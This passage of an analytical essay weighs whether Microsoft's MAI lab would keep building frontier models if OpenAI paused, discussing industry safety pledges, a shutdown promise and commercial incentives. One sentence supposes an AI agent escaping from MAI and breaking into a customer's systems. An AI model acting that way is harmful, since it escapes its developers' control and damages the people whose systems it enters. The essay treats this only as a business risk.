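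Signing would have done little to stop Microsoft from carrying on. The signatories promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Stan writes that the one-page accord includes no penalties or timetable. The four promises also would not require a company to slow down because another had. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, and if those meetings produced an agreement on pacing, Microsoft might not be part of it.

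In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs revealed that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Microsoft was not among the companies named. Two days earlier, Suleyman had declined to tell Herrera whether Microsoft was involved in any upcoming safety pact.

It is unclear whether Microsoft joined the "Paris call for AI safety and security" of November 2026. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI and Cohere among the ten companies that joined, and Google and Meta among those that did not. The companies promised to allow some independent testing and to shut down their systems when things go wrong. If Microsoft signed, this promise could require it to switch off a dangerous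 model, but the signatories have not made clear how anyone would enforce the promise.

### Why Microsoft might carry on

MAI already has staff, chips and a training programme, so Microsoft would carry on by default. Executives would have to decide to stop and explain that decision to shareholders. Even when Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" in mid-September, the MAI-Base-2 run was still going or had finished within the previous week.

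Microsoft could also believe that carrying on was the responsible choice. If both companies stopped, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese laboratories could still advance, and Microsoft would lose its influence over how they did so. It could argue that its models were safer because it had designed them to stay under human control. Any laboratory can make the same argument, which is one reason a pause by a single company is hard to extend to others.

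Microsoft has wanted to depend less on OpenAI since at least 2022, when Nadella worried about Microsoft becoming the next IBM, and a long pause would give it the best opportunity yet to do so. In its consultation on the code of conduct, Microsoft asks "how do we continue to accelerate progress" while keeping the necessary safety limits, as quoted by ITPro. This wording suggests that Microsoft has not already decided to stop if OpenAI does.

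### Why Microsoft might hold back

If OpenAI had said publicly that a model was too dangerous, Microsoft could not later claim that it hadn't known, and plaintiffs would cite the warning in any lawsuit over harm the model did. Microsoft also sells operating systems, cloud services and security software to governments and large companies, and these businesses are worth far more to it than a lead in AI research. An agent that escaped from MAI and broke into a customer's systems could damage all of these businesses.

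Microsoft might also gain little by carrying on. It would need nine months to almost two years to build a successor if it had not already started, whereas OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted days or weeks. It could spend billions of dollars on a model only for OpenAI to resume and overtake it, and it would have angered a partner whose new models it expects to receive until 2032. Most of the models MAI has released are cheap ones for particular jobs, and it can keep improving those without being the first to develop anything dangerous.

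These reasons apply most strongly to a withheld OpenAI model with a known fault, and much less to MAI's own next model, even if it might have the same fault. They also weaken as a pause goes on. After a year, Microsoft would have less reason to expect new models from OpenAI, more customers asking for something better, and probably a successor of its own already in training.
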